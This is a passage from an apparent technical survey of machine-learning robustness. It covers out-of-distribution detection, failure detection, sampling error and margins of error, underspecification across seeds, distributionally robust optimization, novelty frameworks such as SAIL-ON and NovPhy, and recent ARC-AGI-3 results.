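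| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 39.5% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 93.5% |

On SSB-hard, even the best method accepts almost 80% of outsiders. If 1% of inputs were outsiders of this kind, only about 4% of OCO's rejections would be outsiders.

Some of the accepted outsiders may be insiders. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that outsider sets taken from the larger ImageNet collection often contain images that fit one of the 1,000 insider labels. For example, "aqualung" is formally an outsider category, but nearly all of its images show a scuba diver, which is an insider category. This overlap can't explain every acceptance, because every method still accepted more than half of the NINCO images, which people had checked by hand to exclude insiders.

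Larger networks have not solved the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes near outsiders from ImageNet's validation set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of insiders, every combination of a detector and a conventionally trained classifier accepted most of the outsiders. The tests covered 21 detectors and included the network DINOv3-7B, a successor to DINOv2.

Models trained on both images and text allow a different approach. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million images with captions to give matching images and texts similar representations. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, describe detectors that compare an image with the insider labels and also with a large set of other words:

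$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{labels}} e^{\cos(x,t)/T}}{\sum_{t \in \text{labels}} e^{\cos(x,t)/T} + \sum_{t \in \text{other words}} e^{\cos(x,t)/T}}.$$

Here $\cos(x,t)$ measures how well the image $x$ matches the text $t$, and $T$ is a constant. An airplane scores low because it matches "airplane" better than "cat" or "dog". The other words stand in for the outsiders' distribution, so this score is closer to a likelihood ratio than softmax confidence is. Xu and colleagues chose the words by comparing them with insider images instead of insider labels, and improved AUROC on near outsiders by 5.5 points over earlier methods. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* found that the size and choice of this vocabulary are crucial. CLIP has presumably seen many airplanes, so a good result shows that it can recognise things missing from a list of labels, but is much weaker evidence that it can recognise things missing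 from its training data.

Mistakes in building a test can completely change its result. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detector separated CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of faces with an AUROC of 99.9%. The researchers had enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones, which blurred them. When they shrank the larger images instead, AUROC fell to 50.2%, so the detector had apparently relied only on the blur. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces another reversed result to a supposed outsider class that was in the model's training data. The paper also checked 24 standard pairs of insider and outsider sets for this leak. Its test flagged only one pair, which was already expected to be hard, so this mistake is probably uncommon in the standard benchmarks.

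### What should a detector detect?

Li and colleagues argue that refining feature distance or softmax confidence will not make either one measure whether an input comes from a different distribution.

A network's features can fail to separate a new class from the classes it was trained on. In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7% in detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

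They then asked how much a better distance measure could help. For networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of both insiders and outsiders, which a real detector could not do because it doesn't have the outsiders in advance. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, the set of outsiders that Yang and colleagues built. Real detectors did worse than the linear classifier. Li and colleagues call the classifier's shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better.

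A classifier can be unsure about inputs from the sampled population (insiders) and confident about inputs from outside it (outsiders). Many ImageNet photographs, for example, contain several objects, which makes a classifier unsure. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of around 60%. Across 14 networks, such scores accepted over 60% of outsiders on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of insiders. Estimating uncertainty about the model's parameters doesn't solve this, because that uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though an airplane is still an outsider to a classifier trained on any number of cats and dogs.

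Other researchers reply that the origin of an input doesn't matter, and that a detector should flag the inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Yang and colleagues call this failure detection, as opposed to new-class detection, which looks for inputs with no right label. Together with Li and colleagues' criterion, that makes three targets, and they disagree about quite ordinary X-rays:

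| X-ray | New-class detection | Failure detection | Detecting a different distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, classifier right | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Training hospital, classifier wrong | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| New hospital, classifier right | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| New hospital, classifier wrong | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| New disease with no label | Reject | Reject | Reject |

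For a hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses, failure detection is clearly the best of the three. Rejecting a new hospital's X-rays just creates extra work when the classifier labels them correctly. Failure detection also changes how to judge false alarms. Sending the 495 insiders in the base-rate example to a radiologist wastes time if the classifier would have labelled them correctly, but not if many are ambiguous images it would have got wrong.

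Several studies cited by Yang and colleagues found that no newer detector beats plain softmax confidence at failure detection. Their own tests, with nine detectors on 13 network architectures, suggest that the newer methods had improved on older benchmarks mainly by accepting more of the inputs from the sampled population that the classifier mislabels, rather than by rejecting more inputs from outside it. This improves scores on new-class detection, where mislabelled inputs from the population should still be accepted, but it lets more wrong answers through. The newer detectors also reacted more strongly to changes in appearance than to new categories. When a photograph of an ostrich was enlarged by zooming in, the classifier was still 98% sure that it showed an ostrich, but two of the newer detectors gave it scores much closer to those of inputs from outside the population.

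The reply answers only half of Li and colleagues' objection. It explains why low confidence can be a good reason to reject an ambiguous input from inside the sampled population. It does not address the case where a classifier confidently calls an airplane a dog, which is a failure under every definition and which softmax confidence does not detect.

Developers can train a classifier on examples of outsiders. In one method, outlier exposure, they train it to make low-confidence predictions on these examples. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on images that looked different but still belonged to one of the classifier's classes. In a hospital, a classifier trained this way could thus be better at rejecting new diseases but worse at diagnosing patients from elsewhere. Developers can also add an "other" label, but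 this worked only for outsiders similar to the training examples. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as "other", correctly labelled bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

A benchmark needs unfamiliar-looking inputs from within the sampled population as well as inputs from outside it. Gutbrod (2025) separates the two in a benchmark of medical images. When Dai and colleagues added altered and redrawn photographs to the in-population images from ImageNet, OCO's average AUROC fell from 87.8% to 77.4%.

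New-class detection still matters to a hospital that wants to discover a new disease and label it. Softmax confidence is a poor tool for this even when it is low for the new disease, because it is also low for blurred or borderline cases of pneumonia, and someone has to sort through them all.

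## Limited data

A classifier can fail even when its inputs come from the same distribution as its training data. For example, one classifier missed a collapsed lung in a patient with a curved spine, and only 12 of its 40,000 training images showed such a spine. Twelve images may be too few to learn from, and a test set with the same mix of patients will contain too few such cases for anyone to notice the problem.

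### The gap between training error and expected error

The training error of a classifier $f$ is its average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The generalization gap is $R(f) - \hat R_n(f)$, the expected loss minus the training error. If the classifier were fixed before seeing the data, the gap would be zero on average. But a training algorithm picks a classifier because it does well on the training examples, and some of that success is luck. Training error therefore typically underestimates the expected loss, especially with few examples, as Xu and Mannor point out.

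Suppose 1,000 classifiers label X-rays by tossing coins, and developers keep whichever does best on 20 training images. The winner will most likely get 17 right. Its training error is 15%, but its expected error on new images is 50%, a gap of 35 points. With 2,000 training images, a hundred times as many, the winner would get only about 53.6% right, and the gap would be roughly ten times smaller, at under 4 points.

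A standard bound has the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ pattern. For $M$ classifiers fixed in advance and the 0-or-1 loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of them satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 50 points for 20 images and 5 points for 2,000.

Xu and Mannor's bound, described earlier, counts cells instead of classifiers, so it does not require listing every classifier that a neural network might become. However, only one of its two terms shrinks as $n$ grows. Smaller cells reduce the other term, $\epsilon$, but increase the number of cells $K$ very quickly. With only five features, each cut into ten intervals, and two labels, $K$ is 200,000, and reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 28 million examples. A bound of this kind is useless for X-rays with hundreds of thousands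 of pixels.

Other theory has been no more successful on large networks. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) cites experiments in which leading bounds increased with training set size while the actual error decreased. Developers therefore need enough held-out data to estimate expected error.

### Too few examples to measure with

If a classifier has expected accuracy $p$ and developers test it on $n$ independent cases, about 95% of such tests give a score within this margin of $p$:

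$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When a model's measured accuracy is 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 test patients and 0.6 points with 10,000. A group that makes up 1% of those 10,000 has only 100 patients, so the margin for that group is still about 6 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 860 patients from the group. Developers could test 86,000 random patients to find that many, but it is much cheaper to recruit 860 deliberately and report the model's accuracy on them separately.

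Even a 6-point margin is unattainable for the patients with curved spines, because a test set of 10,000 images with the training mix would include only about three of them. If the classifier gets all three right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The formula is an approximation that fails for tiny samples and extreme scores. An exact calculation shows that a classifier that is wrong on 63% of such patients would still get all three right 5% of the time.

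The formula also assumes independent cases. If the 10,000 images come from 500 patients with 20 images each, and errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the test set gives only about as much information as 950 independent images, so the margin is 1.9 points instead of 0.6.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose one scores 90% and the other 92% on 1,000 images. If the scores are treated as independent, the 2-point difference has a margin of 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the classifiers differ in correctness on only 40 images, and the better one gets 30 of those right. The other 960 images don't affect the difference, and its margin falls to about 1.2 points. Readers can't calculate this smaller margin if a benchmark publishes only the two averages.

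### Underspecification

Even a large test set can fail to distinguish classifiers that behave very differently on data from other distributions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which classifier it returns may depend only on the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as a network's starting values.

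"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an experiment in which 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained on ImageNet with only the random seed changed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have considered them interchangeable. On pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the middle 95% of copies range from 15% to 24%. Sampling error can't explain that spread, because its standard deviation on ImageNet's 50,000 test images is only about 0.2 points.

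A larger training set might not help. ImageNet already has over a million training images. If every collapsed lung in a training set appears with a chest tube, a classifier can't learn from even a million such images whether to look at the lung or the tube. It needs images of collapsed lungs without tubes. The curved spines are different because they do occur in the training distribution, so a larger sample would eventually include enough of them.

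More recent work found much greater variation in certified robustness, a stricter measure that requires proof that no change below a given size can alter the label a model gives an input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and worst. Scores picked at random between 0% and 100% would vary about as much. The paper cites a 2021 study by Picard in which ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1% over 50 seeds, though that study used different models.

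Training several copies with different random seeds and keeping the best may improve ordinary accuracy very little. Jordan found in 2023 that seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on another, with a correlation of 3.1%. For certified robustness, the 2026 paper found correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% on two datasets, so the best seed's lead there is at least partly real. Because those two correlations differ so much, developers would still have to check the chosen copy on fresh data.

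### Distributionally robust optimization

Another approach is to plan for an unlucky sample from the start. Suppose a hospital orders a perishable drug every morning. It orders an amount $z$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most it could ever need. The drug costs 1 per unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs 20. If demand is $y$, the day's cost is

$$\ell(z, y) = z + 20\max(y - z,\, 0),$$

a loss that *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses in its experiments.

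Demand was 0.4 on each of 20 recorded days. Ordering 0.4 minimizes the average cost over those days, which is 0.40 a day. But demand reaches 1 on 2% of all days, and a sample of 20 days has a 67% chance of containing no such day. The true expected cost of ordering 0.4 is $0.4 + 0.02 \times 20 \times 0.6 = 0.64$ a day.

This kind of disappointment has a different name in each field. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list "overfitting" in machine learning, the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis and "error maximization" in finance. The remedy they survey is to minimize the worst expected loss over all distributions $Q$ within a distance $r$ of the observed sample $\hat P_n$:

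$$\min_{z}\; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\ell(z,y)].$$

The approach has been traced to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

For the drug, let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. Turning the sample into the true distribution requires moving 2% of days by 0.6, so the two are 0.012 apart. For an order of 0.4, the worst distribution within $r$ of the sample has a share $r/0.6$ of days moved to a demand of 1, which adds $20r$ to the expected cost. Once $r$ exceeds 0.03, ordering the maximum has a lower worst-case cost than ordering 0.4.

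| Radius $r$ | Order | Worst-case expected cost | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a radius of 0.01, the hospital's budget is still too low. At 0.02, the worst-case cost covers the true cost, so the budget is high enough, but the order hasn't changed. At 0.04, the hospital never runs short, but it pays 0.36 a day more than it needs to. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) describes the same trade-off in general terms: the radius should be large enough for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, but a larger radius gives more conservative bounds.

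The hospital doesn't know that the true distance is 0.012, so it needs another way to choose the radius. The 2026 paper on calibration selects the radius by how often the worst-case cost is at least as high as the actual average cost on batches of data. This can't be the only criterion, because a radius of 1 always meets it but leads the hospital to order the maximum.

The radius should also shrink as data accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues describe three cases for a sample of size $n$. If the radius shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the protection becomes negligible next to the sampling error, and the method behaves like ordinary training. If it shrinks more slowly, the protection dominates the sampling error. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the protection acts as a regularizer, a penalty that discourages solutions that fit the sample too closely. The penalty is the worst-case expected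 loss minus the average loss on the sample, which for an order of 0.4 is $20r$. Unlike most ordinary regularizers, which depend only on the model's settings, this one also depends on the data.

When the data have many features, a radius of that size generally can't guarantee that the set contains the true distribution. According to *Robust Processing and Learning*, the number of samples required typically grows exponentially with the number of features. In the usual theory, the required Wasserstein radius shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ samples and $d$ features, so halving it for ten features takes about 1,000 times as much data. But the hospital only needs the worst-case cost to be at least as high as the true cost, which is a weaker requirement.

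The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. Some versions let the worst case change only the weights of the observed examples. That would not help the hospital, whose 20 days are identical, or a network that has memorised its training set, because if every training loss is zero, so is every weighted average of them. The Wasserstein version can move examples to unobserved values, which protects against a demand of 1.

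### Learning curves, few-shot tests and repeated runs

A learning curve plots error on held-out data against the number of training examples. Many curves roughly follow

$$R(n) \approx R_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $R_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose a classifier's error is 20% with 1,000 images, 14% with 4,000 and 11% with 16,000. These points fit $R_\infty = 8\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Limited data then accounts for 3 of the current 11 points, and quadrupling the training set again would remove half of those. The other 8 points need a different remedy. This is probably the most direct way to test whether a failure belongs to this condition, although it depends on the curve keeping its shape, and a classifier that must also withstand attacks may need far more examples. An overall curve can also look flat while the curve for a rare group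 is still falling steeply.

In a few-shot test, a model gets only a few labelled examples of each class, often one or five, and then has to label new ones. With a language model, the labelled examples usually go into the prompt. The result depends heavily on which examples the researchers draw, so they repeat the test with many random draws and report the mean accuracy with a confidence interval. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points between draws, the 95% confidence interval after 600 draws is the mean plus or minus 0.8 points.

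That interval is for the mean accuracy over 600 draws. A hospital with five labelled images of a rare disease has only one draw, and the model's accuracy could easily be 20 points above or below the mean, so the standard deviation between draws is more useful to the hospital. Repeated draws from one dataset also reuse the same images, so the interval doesn't cover how the model would do on another dataset.

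Estimating variance across random seeds reliably requires enough seeds. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares versions of an image-recognition system using three seeds. Two versions averaged 85.17% and 85.27%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.62 to 0.82 points. The interval is wide partly because three values give a poor estimate of the spread, which raises the multiplier in the margin of error from 1.96 to 4.30. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about 35 seeds to distinguish a difference of 0.1 points from zero. The paper rightly says that its result does not establish that the versions perform equally well.

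Developers can use the bootstrap to estimate how results would vary with a different sample, which changing the seed doesn't show. The bootstrap imitates a new sample by drawing $n$ examples from the existing ones with replacement. Resampling the test set gives a margin of error for the test score. Resampling the training set and retraining each time shows how much the classifier depends on its particular training examples, but requires many training runs. Neither method can add a kind of patient that was missing from the original sample.

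### What pretraining saves

Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs. A network that has already learned from millions of images may need labelled X-rays only to connect its existing features to a hospital's labels. The image-and-text model CLIP can sort many everyday photographs without any labelled examples, using only the names of the categories.

The number of labelled examples needed to measure a model's accuracy does not depend on how developers trained it, because the formula for the margin of error has no term for training. Measuring a score of 90% to within 0.6 points takes 10,000 labelled test cases whether the model learned from a million labels or none. A hospital that labels 50 images and uses them all for training may have a very good classifier, but it has no labelled images left to test it on.

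Pretraining doesn't remove underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a family of image models pretrained on very large collections, and found that results on stress tests still varied with the seed. Pretrained features can also lack the distinction a task requires, as Li and colleagues found when they tried to separate new classes from old ones.

Labels from one task may also be a poor substitute for labels from another. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that use a pretrained language model's internal activations to predict when its answers are unreliable. A score of 1 means a probe ranks answers perfectly by reliability, 0 means its ranking is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse than random. In three single-seed comparisons, probes scored about 0.6 on data like their training data, but 0.35,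 −0.33 and 0.30 on a different kind of task.

Differences between random seeds don't seem to explain these drops, since the same pattern appeared across seeds, though variation increased under larger shifts. For one probe on a different task, the standard deviation over seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 when scores were averaged over three datasets. This is about the reduction expected from averaging three independent results, so testing on several datasets is a fairly easy way to make a score more stable.

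### Is scarcity a robustness condition?

*Robust Processing and Learning* counts limited data as a robustness problem. It lists data scarcity alongside attacks and changing environments as a source of uncertainty, and calls generalizability "one constituting aspect of robustness". Distributionally robust optimization can address both sampling error and distribution shift, so it is natural to treat them as one problem.

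The opposing view is that limited data is an ordinary statistical problem rather than a robustness problem. Hornischer observes that robustness in AI usually means immunity to distribution shifts, and a small sample involves no shift. The remedies also differ. More images from the same four hospitals would eventually fix the failure on curved spines, but they would never include an infant. Because chance alone decides which patients enter a random sample, developers can calculate a margin without assuming anything about how the world might change.

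A developer who chose the radius to cover sampling error can't claim protection against a shift, even though the formula is the same. The radius needed for sampling error can shrink towards zero as the sample grows, but the radius needed for a new scanner has to stay as large as the scanner's effect, however many images from the old scanner the developers collect.

A better argument for including scarcity is that the four-part definition of robustness allows any modifier, including the sample that developers happened to draw or the seed they happened to use. Whether performance would have held up with another draw is then a robustness question in the full sense, and a single test score isn't enough to answer it. Even so, the cause of the failure is still ordinary sampling error, and the first remedy to try is still more data of the same kind.

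## Novelty

More data of the same kind would not have prepared the classifier for the new lung disease. The classifier should reject the first few X-rays that show the disease, but it should not keep rejecting such images for years, because the disease is there to stay and a radiologist would have to read every one. The classifier or its maintainers should detect the disease, identify it and add a label for it.

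Research on systems that can do this is called open-world learning. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hotel robot that greets guests by name. When a stranger walks in, the robot must first detect that the face is new, then characterise the newcomer, because a guest, a policeman and a dog call for different responses. If the newcomer is a guest, the robot adapts by asking for a name and learns by taking pictures so that it can recognise the guest next time. The rejection scores used for out-of-population inputs help only with detection.

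The agent in *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) plays a game in which it makes a pogo stick by following a plan. One step is to extract rubber from a tree. After an unannounced change, rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, and only if the agent first places a tap next to it. When the agent finds that the extraction step no longer has its usual effect, it practises that step by trial and error until it works, then stores the new skill and returns to the old plan. This is efficient because the agent relearns one step instead of the whole task. But the method starts only when a step fails, so the agent would not adapt to a change that made its plan slower or more dangerous without causing a step to fail.

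### Novel to whom?

A change in the world may be invisible to an agent, or visible but unimportant. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases by distinguishing three spaces. The world has a state $w$. The agent receives only an observation $x = \mathcal{P}(w)$, where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for its sensors and any processing outside the agent. The agent also has an internal state, which it updates with each observation and uses to choose an action.

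Let $E_t$ be all the world states the agent has experienced up to time $t$, whether or not it remembers them. A new state $w'$ is a world novelty if it is far enough from every one of them:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w.$$

$D_w$ is a task-dependent measure of dissimilarity, and $\delta_w$ is a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same condition with a measure $D_o$ that counts only differences the sensors detect. An agent novelty is an input that the agent treats as new or can't match to any of its internal states.

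The framework also uses regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. World regret takes the best action for someone who knows everything about $w$, and observation regret takes the best action for someone who has only the observations. Combining novelty and regret gives kinds of novelty that can overlap:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | New in the world, in the observations and to the agent | The disease casts an unfamiliar shadow and the classifier flags it |
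| Ignored | New in the world or the observations, but not to the agent | The classifier calls the same shadow "pneumonia" |
| Imperceptible | New in the world but not in the observations | The disease leaves no trace on an X-ray |
| Faux | Not new in the world, but new in the observations or to the agent | A damaged detector draws a line across a healthy lung |
| Managed | New in the world, with almost no regret | The disease looks like pneumonia and responds to the same drugs |
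| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret disagree | The disease looks exactly like pneumonia but needs another drug |

In the nuisance example, "pneumonia" was the best answer anyone could have given from the X-ray, yet the patient got the wrong drug. Counting this as a failure penalizes the classifier for missing something no one could have seen on the X-ray. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring.

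Their worked example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not gravity, the pole's length or the force of a push. To compare two versions of this world, they start both from the same observed state, apply the same push and square the difference between the resulting observations, then average over many states. If the pole ends up at 2.0 degrees in the old world and 2.3 in the new one, that state contributes 0.09. This average is the prediction error of an agent that learned in the old world and now acts in the new one.

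They then changed the world without letting the agent update its model. Moderate changes to gravity or to the length of the pole made its predictions wrong but did not hurt its performance, which surprised them. Presumably the pole falls at a different speed but the agent should still push the same way. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, because it changes which push is right. Once that force exceeds the agent's own push, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so the agent has a large loss but no regret.

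Researchers testing adaptation therefore have to check that the change affects the task. If gravity had changed, this agent would have achieved a perfect score without detecting the change or learning anything.

The framework covers more than lasting changes, so even a single odd input can be a world novelty. A change in how often familiar things occur can also be one if the description of the world includes probabilities, and the bad winter would then count. Researchers choose $D_w$, $D_o$ and the thresholds themselves, so two of them can follow the framework and still disagree about whether the same event is novel.

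### Can a list of changes be open?

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) summarises a more constructive account that Langley proposed in 2020. Langley's account treats novelty as a transformation of the environment and sorts transformations into types such as spatio-temporal, structural, process and constraint. Moving a door would presumably be spatio-temporal, and making a floor slippery would change a process. A researcher can therefore create a test by applying a transformation to a familiar environment, whereas the inequality above can only be used to assess a novelty that someone else has supplied.

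Boult and colleagues object that any such theory must be incomplete, because starting states plus any enumerable set of transformations form a closed world by definition, and novelty is supposed to come from outside it. This is right as a point about definitions, but a closed set can still be far too large for an agent's developers to prepare for. The set of all computer programs, for example, is enumerable and contains every simulated environment anyone could write. The objection has more force against short lists. If developers know that a test draws on eight changes, they can program a response to each. Every test has to draw its changes from somewhere, including tests by researchers who prefer the implicit definition, so in practice tests depend on keeping the particular changes secret.

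The best-known list of novelty levels comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a program of the US defence research agency DARPA. The program defines novelty as a violation of the implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) gives the eight levels that the program's working group agreed on. The examples below are the ones Gamage and colleagues built into a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

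| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without a will of their own | A pig or block in a new colour |
| 2. Agents | Things that act towards a goal | A fan that blows objects to the right |
| 3. Actions | What other agents do | A familiar updraught pushes harder |
| 4. Relations | Static relationships between things | The slingshot moves from the left side to the right |
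| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another | Round wooden objects repel each other and attract everything else |
| 6. Environments | Constraints on everything | Gravity pulls upwards |
| 7. Goals | What other agents aim at | The updraught starts pushing objects down |
| 8. Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes | A storm begins once the first bird is dead |

Doctor and colleagues call the sixth level "rules", and *NovPhy* swaps the fourth and fifth. The boundaries between levels are somewhat arbitrary, since a fan, for example, only loosely counts as an agent with a goal. The levels also don't measure difficulty, so SAIL-ON graded that separately as easy, medium or hard. The list is most useful for checking coverage, since an agent that copes with new colours has passed only one of the eight levels.

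### A test with an unannounced change

The standard SAIL-ON test consists of many trials. Each trial begins with normal episodes, switches to the changed world after a random number of them, and stays there until the end. If the change always came after episode 20, an agent that knew this could report the change without detecting it. Between trials, the testers return the agent to its original state so that it can't carry over what it learned.

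Four quantities describe the result:

- The detection rate is the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it has happened and not before.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of trials in which it reports a change too early.
- The detection delay is the average number of changed episodes up to and including the first report, counting only correctly detected trials.
- Relative performance is the success rate after the change divided by the success rate before it.

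Suppose a warehouse robot sorts parcels, and partway through each trial the conveyor belt starts running backwards. Each trial has 20 episodes after the change.

| Trial | Episodes before the change | First report | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Episode 15 | Detected | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | Episode 9 | False alarm | – |
| 3 | 17 | Episode 24 | Detected | 7 |
| 4 | 25 | None | Missed | – |
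| 5 | 14 | Episode 16 | Detected | 2 |

The detection rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is 20%, and the robot misses the change in the remaining 20% of trials. The average delay is (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 episodes. A robot that detected only the change in trial 5 would look faster, with a delay of 2 episodes, despite missing far more changes. The delay is therefore hard to interpret without the detection rate.

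The chance of a false alarm also depends on how long the normal phase lasts. If the robot has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each normal episode, it raises at least one in about 4% of trials with 4 normal episodes, but in 33% of trials with 40. False alarms can also do harm. Doctor and colleagues describe moving a planning system for underwater vehicles from a simulator to the sea, where noise keeps producing mismatches between the sensor readings and the system's model. The vehicle can then get stuck replanning, drift off course and lose contact with its operators.

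Suppose the robot sorted 90% of parcels correctly before the change. In successive blocks of five episodes after it, the robot sorts 20%, 44%, 72% and 80% correctly. Its average after the change is 54%, which is 60% of its earlier performance. Over the last ten episodes it averages 76%, or 84% of its earlier performance. A robot that fell to 54% and stayed there would have the same overall average without having adapted. A test should report both the average over the whole changed phase, which is higher when recovery is faster, and the level at the end, which shows how complete the recovery was.

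### People against agents in NovPhy

Gamage and colleagues applied each of their eight changes to five kinds of physical task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, which makes 40 combinations. They designed every changed task so that the player can't avoid the novelty, and paired it with a normal task whose solution stops working after the change. This guards against novelties that make no difference, but as they acknowledge, it makes detection trivial in principle, since an agent only has to notice when its usual shots fail.

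The study tested 47 people, none of them experienced at the game, and 11 agents. People reported the change correctly in 96% of trials, with an average delay of 1.07 tasks, so they mostly noticed it at once. Datalab, a rule-based program, was the best of the agents that had to detect the change for themselves. It reported the change correctly in about 45% of trials, with a delay of around 8 tasks.

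The next table gives success rates late in the changed phase. The DQN agents learn by trial and error how valuable each shot is. The fixed version stops learning before the test, and the adaptive version has an added component for open-world learning.

| Novelty | People | Adaptive DQN | Fixed DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95% | 79% | 65% |
| Agents | 85% | 73% | 6% |
| Actions | 78% | 56% | 7% |
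| Relations | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Interactions | 69% | 75% | 10% |
| Environments | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| Goals | 78% | 45% | 7% |
| Events | 76% | 21% | 27% |

People and agents took different tests. People played 1 to 4 normal tasks and 4 changed ones, while agents played up to 40 of each. This gave agents more opportunities for false alarms, but also far more practice. The testers also told the learning agents when the change happened, while people had to find out for themselves. The adaptive agent therefore had a large advantage when it beat people on interactions, and it had not reached the human level within the first four tasks.

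The agents scored zero on relations and environments because they aimed with a ready-made trajectory planner that assumes the normal slingshot and gravity, and they could not replace it. Without those two novelties, the adaptive agent averages 58% and people average 80%, a smaller gap than in the full table.

People can also cope with a change without noticing it. When the updraught grew stronger in the simplest kind of task, people adapted equally well whether or not they had reported anything new. They probably just corrected their aim. That is good enough for a single player, but an operator who wants to know that a machine has drifted out of its normal conditions would still need the change to be reported.

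### Unfamiliar games in late 2026

The *NovPhy* agents are small programs from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. The most prominent recent test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. There are 25 public games. *Schema* (2026) reports another 55 for tests that the foundation runs and 55 for its competition.

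The score rewards models for completing levels and for using few actions. The foundation's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that takes more actions than this loses credit quadratically, so taking twice as many leaves about a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in early September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Smaller models still score low, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% in October.

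The top scores depend on how the software around the model handles memory. In the foundation's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the "provider adapter" setup, it keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores from the foundation's December results.

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard setup |
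|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
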